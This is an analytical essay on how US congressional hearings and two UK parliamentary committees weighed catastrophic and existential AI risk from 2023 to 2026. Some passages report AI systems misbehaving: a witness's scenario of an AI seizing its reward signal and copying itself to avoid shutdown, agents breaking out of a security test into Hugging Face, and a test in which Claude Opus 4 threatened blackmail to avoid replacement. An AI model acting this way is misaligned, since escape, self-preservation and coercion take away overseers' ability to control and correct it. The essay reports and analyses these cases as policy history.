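Five senators attended in July and four spoke. Every question specifically about catastrophe came from Blumenthal, the chair. Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do "right now", and Amodei warned in his answer that without restraints by 2025 or 2026 "we're going to have a really bad time". Hawley's next question was about paying people for their data. The shift in the hearing's attention was therefore mostly due to Blumenthal.

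Accounts of the Senate Judiciary hearing of 25 July 2023 emphasised different subjects. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the "substantive discussion of existential risks", though the organisation campaigned on such risks and had picked quotations to match. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* quoted his warning about controlling AI, then turned first to election security. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered supply chains, the offshoring of jobs and Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms.

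### The framework as a commitment

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation. As Blumenthal later summarised it, companies developing high-risk AI would need a licence and have to meet transparency requirements. An independent body with expertise in AI would oversee them. Rules would cover watermarking and telling people when AI was being used, and companies would be liable when their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm.

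Almost all of the framework's ideas had been raised before the July warnings. Altman had asked for licensing in his opening statement in May, Marcus, Graham and Welch had backed an agency, and Hawley had asked why Congress did not "just let people sue you". The main change between May and the framework was in Blumenthal's own position on an agency. The framework is also ambiguous about which danger it addresses. A licence for "high risk" development would suit both a senator worried about pandemics and one worried about fraud, without either having to persuade the other.

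The senators described their proposals as the result of testimony, but testimony did not change Blumenthal's mind about Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. In July he said that witnesses had told them the law should not apply to AI, and that "based on that feedback" he and Hawley had introduced a bill to say so. In May, though, he had recalled advocating the abolition of Section 230 some fifteen years earlier. The testimony may have given him the occasion for the bill, and it surely helped with colleagues.

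A framework commits its sponsors less than a bill does, since it has no legal text to vote on. Blumenthal was still calling his a "draft framework" a year later.

### The insiders' hearing

People who had worked inside the companies testified at the sixth hearing, on 17 September 2024. In his opening statement, published in *Transcript* (Hendrix 2024), Blumenthal started with foreign interference in elections, fake sexual images of schoolchildren, and scams that copied a relative's voice. He then said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) offered "even more frightening prospects for harm". He said it could deceive people and have "a mind of its own when it comes to warfare". He still had both sets of worries more than a year after the July 2023 hearing.

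Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board in November 2023, said the public tended to treat talk of human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while many people in AI companies treated it as a serious goal. She said many of them thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three, and that many believed it could at worst lead to "literal human extinction". She acknowledged the uncertainty and proposed measures that would be useful either way, including outside audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

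William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI, on the team that researched how to control advanced systems. He thought AGI was plausible in as little as three years. He reported that a new OpenAI model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. This gives some support to Amodei's forecast of a year before, though it falls well short of supplying every missing step to a novice. He also told the senators that for long periods he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, and that his old team no longer existed. Unlike a forecast, these were observations that the company could confirm or deny.

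The other two witnesses focused more on present harms. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, described how the pressure to launch products keeps companies from studying whom those products may hurt. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, told senators about a joke he had heard in the industry that compared them to a bear chasing a group of runners. The bear eats the slowest runner, so a company only has to do better on safety than some other company.

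An insider's testimony about a company's honesty drew Hawley into the subject of safety where the professors' argument about superhuman machines had not, probably because he already distrusted the companies. He read out Altman's assurance from May 2023 that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company that way, but that the issue was how much testing was enough and who decided. She gave an example already reported in the press, Microsoft's release of GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Hawley then asked directly whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, a kind of question he had not put to the July witnesses.

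Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, asked how the government could regulate an industry whose technology it could not match. In May 2023 he had doubted that Congress could respond quickly and with enough expertise, and the warnings had not resolved that doubt.

### Whether the hearings sidelined present harms

Leach argues that the six hearings also went wrong because the technology industry taught senators a set of assumptions that pushed aside the harms of existing AI. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded their testimony, and found three beliefs that senators and witnesses shared.

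The first belief was that AI could bring tremendous benefits, such as curing cancer. Another was that nobody can stop its development. She calls the last "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that advances the country's values and interests against its rivals. She thinks these beliefs make any harm seem acceptable and strong regulation seem futile or unpatriotic.

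She gives many quotations, but she was looking for beliefs that served the industry and did not count how often anyone expressed contrary ones. Her figures for the witnesses are also inconsistent. She writes that 21 people testified, but elsewhere that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen" participants. Her list has 21 names, of which she labels eight simply as technology industry and three more, including Marcus and Bengio, as industry and something else. The industry share is therefore 38% without those three and 52% with them, while ten of sixteen would be 63%. The higher figures depend on counting people who had come to ask for stricter rules as industry voices.

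Leach also claims that senators dropped the qualifications that witnesses attached to the benefits. At the end of the July hearing, for example, Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer and stopping climate change. Leach ends the quotation there, but his sentence went on to describe "a vast variety of potentially productive uses", which kept the qualification. Another of her examples is from Durbin's opening statement in May, before any witness had spoken.

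The claim fits forecasts of danger better, though she does not apply it to them. Bengio had said human-level AI might take a few years or decades. Within two hours, with the witnesses still present, Blumenthal had turned a nuanced forecast into an alarming one. He told them "I think all of you agree we're not decades away" and put superhuman AI at perhaps a couple of years. Bengio replied that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that it could still take a couple of decades. Amodei said truly autonomous systems were further off than the two to three years he had given for biological risks.

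Leach's account of who influenced whom has a similar problem. She quotes an NVIDIA executive, William Dally, saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, using the same image. But Booker said it in May 2023, and Dally did not testify until September. She also quotes Klobuchar on an "American way of putting things in place" as an example of AI nationalism, but Klobuchar was arguing for guardrails so that the United States would not have to defer to other countries' rules.

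Her conclusion that the current harms of AI went "largely unconsidered" is hard to reconcile with the hearings. The subcommittee devoted its fourth hearing to journalism, with testimony from the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, two media trade associations and a journalism professor. It devoted its fifth to election deepfakes, with testimony from three companies in the synthetic media business and David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state. Voters in his state had received a telephone call in January 2024 in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. Altman's remark that the senators had spent most of the May hearing on current risks was also fair.

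Her claim about which present harms got attention is better supported. She names energy use, environmental damage and discrimination among those the hearings neglected. In July, for example, no senator asked about energy, and climate change came up only as something AI might help to stop. Senators tended to pursue harms to voters, children, musicians, newspapers and workers, groups that most of the senators already had bills or campaigns about. If something drew attention away from AI's environmental harms, it was more likely these other present harms than extinction, which only one senator asked much about.

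### The Insight Forums and the road map

In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine AI Insight Forums for senators. The guests included heads of technology companies, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates. The forums took place behind closed doors, and there is no public transcript, only statements that participants submitted. Researchers therefore cannot code the senators' questions as they can for a hearing.

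One of the forums, in December 2023, covered risk, alignment and guarding against "doomsday scenarios". Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argued that the danger of extinction was real and called for strong government action. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, submitted a statement arguing that doomsday scenarios should not drive policy. Senators could have treated this disagreement between experts as a reason either for caution or for waiting.

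Schumer's group of four senators published its road map for AI policy, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. Its best-known proposal was to raise federal spending on non-military AI to at least $32 billion a year. The road map mentions existential risk once, though passages about testing or weapons may address the same dangers in other words. Still, the senators had devoted one of their nine forums to the subject and made very little of it in their recommendations. The Lords had given extinction even less attention in 2018.

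### Why the concern faded

Blumenthal spoke at least as strongly about AGI in September 2024 as he had in July 2023, but the Senate as a whole failed to act on the warnings. There are three competing accounts of why.

Blumenthal favoured industry lobbying as the explanation for the Senate's failure to vote on licensing. He told the insiders that companies always say they support regulation, "just not that regulation", and that they have armies of lobbyists and lawyers. Altman asked senators for licensing in 2023 but argued in 2025 against requiring companies to get approval before release, which fits this explanation. But the Senate had just passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to three, although technology trade groups opposed that bill too. Lobbying may have helped to stop it in the House, where it never got a floor vote, but lobbying does not explain why a majority of senators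 were ready to vote on children's safety and not on licensing.

Another explanation is that the warnings of catastrophe lacked a concrete threat. Amodei had pointed to 2025 and 2026, and by May 2024 nobody had used AI to carry out a biological attack. Insiders could not say how urgent the risk was. When Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". By contrast, senators could point to victims of deepfakes, from Taylor Swift to middle school pupils.

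The remaining account is competition with China. Altman warned in May 2023 that a regulator might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". By September 2024 Hawley was complaining that witness after witness had used this as a reason for Congress to do little or nothing. Toner called it "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said that China regulated its own AI companies quite heavily and was struggling with a weak economy and restricted access to chips, and that light regulation could help American firms by making consumers trust their products. Russell had said in July 2023 that Chinese systems were mostly copies and not nearly as good as American ones. The threat from China led Hawley to want more control, at least over supply chains.

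Of the three, the lack of a concrete threat fits the record best, because it separates the subjects on which the Senate acted from those on which it did not. Companies also lobbied on children's safety, where the Senate did act, and the argument about China was already being made in May 2023, when enthusiasm for licensing was highest. Both probably counted for more because the danger was still a forecast. A senator asked to accept a definite cost to American companies would want to know what the country would gain, and in 2024 the best anyone could offer was a range of dates for when the danger might arrive.

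## Two UK committees that weighed the same risks in 2023–24

While Blumenthal and Hawley were holding their hearings, two committees at Westminster were taking evidence on the same risks. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinises the government's science department, ran its inquiry from October 2022 to May 2024. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which covers media and the creative industries, ran a shorter inquiry into large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and reported in February 2024. The Commons committee kept existential risk on its list of problems for the government to address, while the Lords committee called the concern exaggerated. Their practical advice differed less than these positions suggest, and much of the difference came from the questions each committee had set itself.

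### How existential risk entered the Commons inquiry

The MPs began with familiar concerns, which UK Parliament listed as biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *House of Commons Select Committee seeks evidence on AI regulation* (2022), they asked who should regulate AI, whether existing law was fit for purpose and what the UK could learn from other countries. The call for evidence did not mention extinction or loss of control. Replies were due by 25 November 2022, a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

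The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first public session of its AI inquiry on 25 January 2023, four months before the extinction statement. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), begins with the chair, Greg Clark, reading out three questions written by ChatGPT on ethics, jobs and the balance between innovation and harm. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked about biased data and a man in America who had spent a week in jail for a robbery in a place he had never visited. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, then asked what risks AI posed to its users and to people who encountered it "in everyday life". Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, replied that superhuman AI "could kill everyone".

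Cohen explained this by comparing AI to a trained animal. A dog that gets a treat for obeying will obey unless it finds the cupboard where the treats are, while a bear would take them by force. Developers similarly train AI by giving it positive feedback for doing what they want. A system much cleverer than its trainers could get the feedback more reliably by seizing control of it, and would then use as much energy as possible to keep that control, leaving none for people. Cohen thought this applied only to systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. He said regulators could forbid those designs and still allow most of the economically valuable ones.

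Two Conservative members, Stephen Metcalfe and Aaron Bell, were sceptical. Metcalfe asked why people could not "just pull the plug". Cohen answered that a clever system would avoid raising suspicion until it had copied itself to another machine. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and changed the subject. Bell compared the worry to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe, and asked whether it could realistically be a problem within, say, 30 years. Cohen said yes, because academics had stopped worrying about CERN after looking closely at it but were still concerned about AI after doing the same. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, agreed that the bleak scenario was realistic and said AI could threaten people as people had threatened the dodo.

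About ten of the first 46 questions concerned superhuman AI or disaster, a large share for a subject the call for evidence had not mentioned. The witnesses had raised it in their written evidence. Bell introduced his question by saying that the session had reached the "slightly bleaker part" of that evidence, where they used the phrase "existential risk". The committee chose the witnesses after reading their evidence, but it had not sought out people who held that view. Outside Parliament, the session drew less attention as a warning about extinction. Computer Weekly led its account with Osborne's concern that technology companies were dropping safeguards to keep up with competitors.

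### From "some people think" to "low probability"

The MPs went on to discuss existential risk in both of their reports, but in different words and with different evidence.

| Stage | What MPs asked or wrote | Main evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Call for evidence, October 2022 | Nothing | None |
| First session, January 2023 | Is it realistic within 30 years? | Osborne and Cohen |
| Interim report, August 2023 | "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life" | Newspapers, government advisers, a little of the committee's own evidence |
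| Final report, May 2024 | It "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored" | Government papers and an international scientific report |

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), sets out twelve challenges for the government, with bias first and "the Existential challenge" last. Between January and the summer, the MPs had heard from Google, BT and Microsoft, among others, and the extinction statement had appeared. Only three of the thirteen footnotes in the passage on existential risk cite the inquiry's own evidence. Two cite Osborne and Cohen, and the third cites a written submission by Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and Richard Moulange of Cambridge. They described how AI could help people develop biological weapons or undermine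 nuclear deterrence. According to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, they wanted regulation that anticipates extreme risks.

Five of the other footnotes cite the press. One cites a Financial Times article in which Ian Hogarth, whom the government had since appointed to chair its AI taskforce, warned that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Another cites an interview with Matt Clifford, a government adviser, who expected models within two years that could kill "many humans, not all humans". Osborne and Cohen introduced the subject, but it probably stayed in the report because people close to the government were saying similar things by June. The MPs left out Cohen's statement that AI could kill everyone but quoted his argument for a treaty. He imagined a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that in fact kills everyone, and argued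 that nobody who understood what it did would race to press it.

The committee gave attention to existential risk without deciding whether to believe in it, and it showed little sign of having changed its beliefs. Elsewhere in the interim report, it warned against seeing AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Cohen's scenario depends on a machine that makes independent decisions.

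In early November 2023 the government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where ministers and technology companies discussed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A week later the committee questioned the Prime Minister's representative to the summit. Its notice, *Prime Minister's representative to AI Summit questioned on UK approach* (2023), contrasted the summit's "potentially existential threats" with the committee's own twelve challenges, which the committee said concerned "the real world effects of AI right now", though one of the twelve was existential risk.

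Michelle Donelan, the Science Secretary, was the witness at the last session, on 13 December. The members' first 24 questions in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) were about the lack of an AI bill, the government's plans for regulators, and staffing. Clark mentioned the Covid pandemic as a lesson in preparing for unexpected threats, but he was asking for a published review of regulators' powers. Donelan was a minister, not a researcher, so this does not prove that members had lost interest in catastrophic risk.

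In 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported the government's assessment that existential risks were "high impact but low probability", without endorsing it. The committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), states that this assessment "appears to be accurate". None of the seven footnotes to this passage cites a witness to the inquiry. One cites a scientific report written for the AI summit in Seoul, although that report found no consensus among experts about how likely such outcomes were.

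The MPs' recommendation was modest but more definite than in 2023. They said regulators should concentrate on "here-and-now impacts", while the national security apparatus should take primary responsibility for existential risk, with support from the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to test frontier models.

### The Lords committee's probabilities and dates

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement. It considered only large language models and their "likely trajectories" over the next three years. It heard 41 witnesses, and its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, who had told the Lords in 2017 that general AI was not in sight. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), rated harms on the scale used in the National Risk Register, the government's list of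 the gravest threats to the country, and gave dates for when they might occur.

| Risk | Severity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cyber attacks, terrorism, disinformation and child abuse images | Minor to moderate (up to 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions of pounds) | The most immediate security risks over three years |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions of pounds | Not likely within three years, but impossible to rule out |
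| Existential risk | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten |

The peers took catastrophic risk seriously. They described how a model might help someone release a pathogen, how autonomous agents might carry out advanced hacking, and how a model connected to the power or water supply might fail suddenly. When they asked about warning signs, Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said scientists had good indicators for pandemics but "we do not have that spelled out" for the more catastrophic AI risks. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish warning indicators as an immediate priority.

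Stuart Russell influenced the recommendations too. He told the peers that a nuclear operator must show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that no developer of language models could do the same. He also said that companies were adding safety after building their systems, which "just does not work". The committee asked the institute to find ways of encouraging developers to make models "safe by design" instead of relying on guardrails added later. The committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models.

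On existential risk, the peers drew more on Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the language-model company Cohere, who did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell agreed that these models were "not on the direct path" to superintelligence but said they were "a piece of the puzzle". He thought current systems could not make and carry out the long-term plans needed to overcome human resistance, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The two answers are compatible, because Blunsom was talking only about large language models and Russell about what researchers might build with them. The peers nevertheless drew a conclusion about existential risk in general.

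They also cited surveys of people in the industry that gave a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035. That supports the ten-year forecast, since a machine of that ability might not cause a catastrophe. But the peers' wording leaves the size of the risk unclear. In the same sentence, they called it a "remote chance" and said it was "highly likely" not to materialise within a decade. If they used these terms as British intelligence analysts do, a remote chance is at most about 5%, while "highly likely" means about 80–90%, which would leave a 10–20% chance of catastrophe.

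Given either estimate, it is hard to see why the committee's summary called the concern "exaggerated". None of the witnesses cited in the passage had put a number on the danger, so the committee had no higher figure to reject. A low probability also does not by itself make the risk a low priority. A 1% chance of killing all of the UK's almost 70 million people amounts to nearly 700,000 expected deaths, several hundred times the register's threshold for a catastrophe.

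### Why the peers asked the government to rebalance

Another reason the peers wanted less emphasis on existential risk was that the government had changed direction. In the autumn of 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to the end of the decade. It disbanded its AI Council and the advisory board of its data ethics centre. Dame Wendy Hall, who had testified beside Wooldridge and Bostrom in 2017, told the peers that ministers had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" and were neglecting skills, adoption by industry and help for disrupted sectors.

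Another reason was commercial. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said that people who work on commercial models acquire the skills that safety work needs. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a country without its own AI industry would lose influence over international standards. If they were right, neglecting business would eventually weaken safety as well.

The peers were also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, said big AI companies might use "speculative claims of AI risk" to win protection from competitors. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that these companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, has used almost the same words, which suggests that she took note of the argument. But the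 peers acknowledged that witnesses had commercial reasons to play risks down as well as up. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies that strict safety rules could burden, and Blunsom's employer sells the models he was judging.

Several officials disagreed that the balance had tipped. McLean said the government's work was still balanced even if its rhetoric had changed. Hogarth argued for dealing with the national security problem first because it was urgent. The spending figures partly support McLean. The government had announced £900 million for computing power in March 2023 and another £500 million in November, together three and a half times the institute's budget. The peers had a stronger case about the attention ministers gave to frontier safety than about money.

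### Why the two committees differed

Their terms of reference partly explain the difference. The MPs were studying the governance of AI as a whole, so they could include existential risk in a list of twelve problems without displacing any of the others. The peers were asking what the government should do about one kind of system over three years. Because their committee covers the creative industries, they gave copyright its own chapter and said they had "even deeper concerns" about it than about competition.

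The makeup of the witness panels also mattered. The MPs heard about extinction from Osborne and Cohen together, with no expert on the panel to contradict them, so any objections had to come from members. The peers questioned Russell alongside Blunsom and two people from companies that fight hacking and disinformation. Members who have heard experts disagree have more reason to look for a middle position and less reason to follow the boldest witness.

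The largest effect probably came from asking for probabilities and dates, because the length of the period can decide the answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe every year. The chance of at least one within n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

- within 3 years, about 3%
- within 10 years, about 10%
- within 30 years, about 26%

Someone who believed this could accept the peers' forecast that the catastrophe would almost certainly not happen within three years and was highly likely not to happen within ten, and also tell Bell that it was a realistic problem within 30. The two committees could therefore have held the same beliefs and still placed opposite emphasis on the risks. If the risk grows as AI becomes more capable, shorter periods look even safer relative to longer ones.

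Asking for dates led the peers to separate catastrophic from existential risk, which the MPs largely ran together, and to discover that there were no agreed warning signs. It also produced forecasts that people can check. But on existential risk the peers, like the 2018 committee, took little account of how long precautions take to prepare. They knew that rules can arrive late, and gave the example of seatbelts, which were invented in 1885 but which drivers did not have to wear until 1983. They did not ask how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligent system, though Russell had told them that the biggest safety problems needed fundamental changes in design.

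The Bletchley summit took place between the MPs' interim report and the peers' report. In August 2023 MPs were urging the government to prepare for the summit and for legislation. By February 2024 ministers had held the summit and founded the institute, so peers were more likely to notice what the government had left out. After the summit the MPs also gave more attention to present harms, which suggests that the change in government policy affected both committees.

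The two committees gave similar advice. Both wanted somebody to keep watching for existential risk while most regulators dealt with nearer problems. The peers went further on catastrophic risk and called for mandatory tests. In their final report, the MPs cited the peers on open models and on systems nobody can explain, but not on existential risk.

### How the government responded

The MPs' interim report had called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech, in which the government announces its legislation, but the November 2023 speech contained no such bill. The government's formal reply came out on 16 November, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

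Donelan defended the decision in December. She said the next models were due within six months and a bill takes about a year, so the agreement companies made at Bletchley to allow testing before release would work sooner. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually. Clark reminded her that her department had proposed a legal duty on regulators to follow its AI principles, and asked how a bill with a single clause could stifle innovation. Donelan said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on only that aspect.

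Her case depended on companies keeping a voluntary promise. The peers thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. The MPs noted in their final report that the institute was reportedly having trouble getting access to unreleased models, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused. The peers had called existential risk exaggerated and the MPs had kept it on their list, but both committees distrusted the government's main safeguard.

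Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, acknowledged to the peers that the government's tone had swung between stressing innovation and stressing risk, and said he hoped to give the two equal emphasis. When the peers wrote to ask whether the government was expanding its work against near-term threats such as disinformation, it listed existing programmes but declined to say.

A general election in July 2024 brought in a Labour government, which promised in its first King's Speech to seek legislation on the most powerful models. It published its reply to the MPs' final report on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report came out. The Lords debated the peers' report in November 2024, and Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records Lord Strasburger's alarm at the "breakneck pace" of development without meaningful regulation.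 The government has since renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The peers had asked it to appoint advisers with expertise beyond security, including ethicists and social scientists.

### The peers' forecasts in December 2026

Counting from publication on 2 February 2024, the three-year forecasts have about two months left, and the ten-year forecast has more than seven years.

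| Forecast | Period ends | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models are unlikely to outclass the best closed ones | February 2027 | Correct so far: the best open models are some months behind |
| A catastrophic event is not likely | February 2027 | Correct so far |
| An existential event will almost certainly not happen | February 2027 | Correct so far |
| An existential event is highly likely not to happen | February 2034 | Too early to judge |

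Nearly three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the long-term danger. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of getting through three years would still be 97%, almost the same as if there were no risk.

The peers' reasons for confidence are easier to test and have held up less well. They imagined agents that could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks, and said such capabilities did not yet exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Nobody died, and the incident was far below the register's catastrophic level, but it was a real case of something the peers had discussed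 as a possibility.

The peers had also recorded Russell's point that systems could not carry out long-term plans. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. That project was supervised and had a clear goal, which makes it very different from outwitting people who are trying to resist. But it was a much longer task than the language models of 2023 could manage, and it came well within the 20 years that Russell had refused to promise.

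The peers hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better and developers became more responsible. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop.

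## Parents, China and laboratory tests in Congress in 2025

The two British committees differed over extinction partly because they had asked different questions. Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate also changed with the question. In May 2023 he asked senators to license powerful AI models, but on 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that making developers get government approval in advance would be "disastrous". In June, members of a House committee on China discussed a laboratory test in which a model attempted blackmail. In September, parents told a Senate subcommittee what they believed chatbots had done to their children.

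### Altman before a different chair

By 2025 Republicans had won the White House and both houses of Congress, and Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gave the hearing's aim as finding ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". All four witnesses came from companies that sell AI or the computing behind it: Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. In 2023 Gary Marcus had sat beside Altman and told senators that Altman had not named his worst fear, but nobody on the 2025 panel had much reason to challenge him in that way.

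Cruz opened by presenting a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". According to the transcript on Hendrix's site, Tech Policy Press, Altman said Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script. He talked about learning to program in his childhood home in St Louis and did not mention risk. Later Cruz asked how much it would harm America in the AI race to copy the European Union with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, and Altman gave his "disastrous" answer. Other senators asked about regulation in different terms and got milder answers.

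| Senator | Question to Altman | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz, Republican | How harmful would heavy-handed prior approval be? | "Disastrous" |
| Brian Schatz, Democrat | Is self-regulation sufficient? | No, "some policy is good" |
| Amy Klobuchar, Democrat | Is a risk-based approach to regulation best? | Yes, it "makes a lot of sense" |
| John Hickenlooper, Democrat | Could voluntary independent evaluations help? | Yes, outside testers are a critical part of the process |
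| Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Do we need the federal standards institute, NIST, to set standards? | Not needed, but "can be helpful" |

Cruz's question assumed that the rules would be heavy-handed, and Schatz objected that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval. Cruz had also given a misleading example. He said that SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, had been overwhelmingly defeated, and none of the witnesses corrected him. The blogger thezvi says in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that the bill would have required developers to tell the state when they trained a frontier model, share their safety plan and take reasonable care against catastrophe.

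The wording of the questions does not explain everything. Altman had proposed licensing in his own opening statement in 2023, but in 2025 he volunteered that he was nervous about anyone setting standards too early. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the other three witnesses answered Cantwell's question with a plain yes. Altman explained his change of position to Schatz by saying that he had learned more "about how the world works" and was more afraid that policy could go too far.

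There are less flattering explanations. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, and Axios (2025) also reported that the tone in Congress had shifted dramatically towards little or no regulation. OpenAI also had more to lose. Altman said ChatGPT had been a curiosity when he last testified and now had more than 500 million users a week, and he complained that Europe's approval process already delayed new products there. The transcript doesn't show how much his testimony reflected his company's interests rather than what he had learned.

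No senator reminded him of his licensing proposal or asked whether he still thought superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence. He had changed his policy position without saying that the danger had shrunk. That makes both appearances less useful as expert testimony to a legislator trying to judge the danger. If a company head tends to recommend whatever suits his business and his audience, he will probably do so whether the danger is large or small.

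Catastrophic risk hardly came up. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better about the Terminator knowing that the witnesses were "behind the wheel". Smith said export rules should forbid uses involving pandemics and nuclear weapons. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself beyond human understanding. Altman said people should approach it with "humility and some caution". Fetterman then moved on and thanked the witnesses.

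Present harms got only slightly more attention than extinction. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked about discrimination in mortgages and hiring, Klobuchar about deepfakes, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, about job losses. Most questions were about electricity, building permits, chips and China. If anything distracted senators from present harms that morning, it was competition with China, which left even less time for extinction.

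### How a hearing on China reached loss of control

The House Select Committee on China had also planned a hearing on how America could outpace authoritarian regimes, according to *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). The chair, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened it on 25 June by talking about a new Cold War and smuggled chips.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, then played a film clip. According to the transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he introduced it as a scene from *The Matrix*, though thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, doubted that it was. Krishnamoorthi said it showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army" that had broken free of human control, and explained that the army was a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He called the nightmare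 scenario a "wake-up call for Congress", whereas the chair of the House Science Committee had mentioned killer robots from films in 2019 to set them aside.

He went straight from the film to China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans. A government using AI to control people is a different danger from an AI that nobody controls, but combining them let members discuss loss of control without leaving the subject of the hearing or criticising an American company.

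Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, separated the two dangers more clearly than any other witness. He said the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. The second pitted "humanity against time", he said, because any country that built such a system might lose control of it. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponisation. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, Washington should consider narrow talks with Beijing about them.

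The other two witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had appeared before the House Science Committee for OpenAI in 2019. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) wrote that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient". He told members about the blackmail test to illustrate the risk of accidents.

Anthropic had asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company, and gave it emails implying that an executive who was having an affair would soon replace it. In some versions of the scenario, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. The test showed that a model could do this in an extreme situation designed by researchers, but did not measure how often one would do it in ordinary use. Clark said it was not yet happening in the real world.

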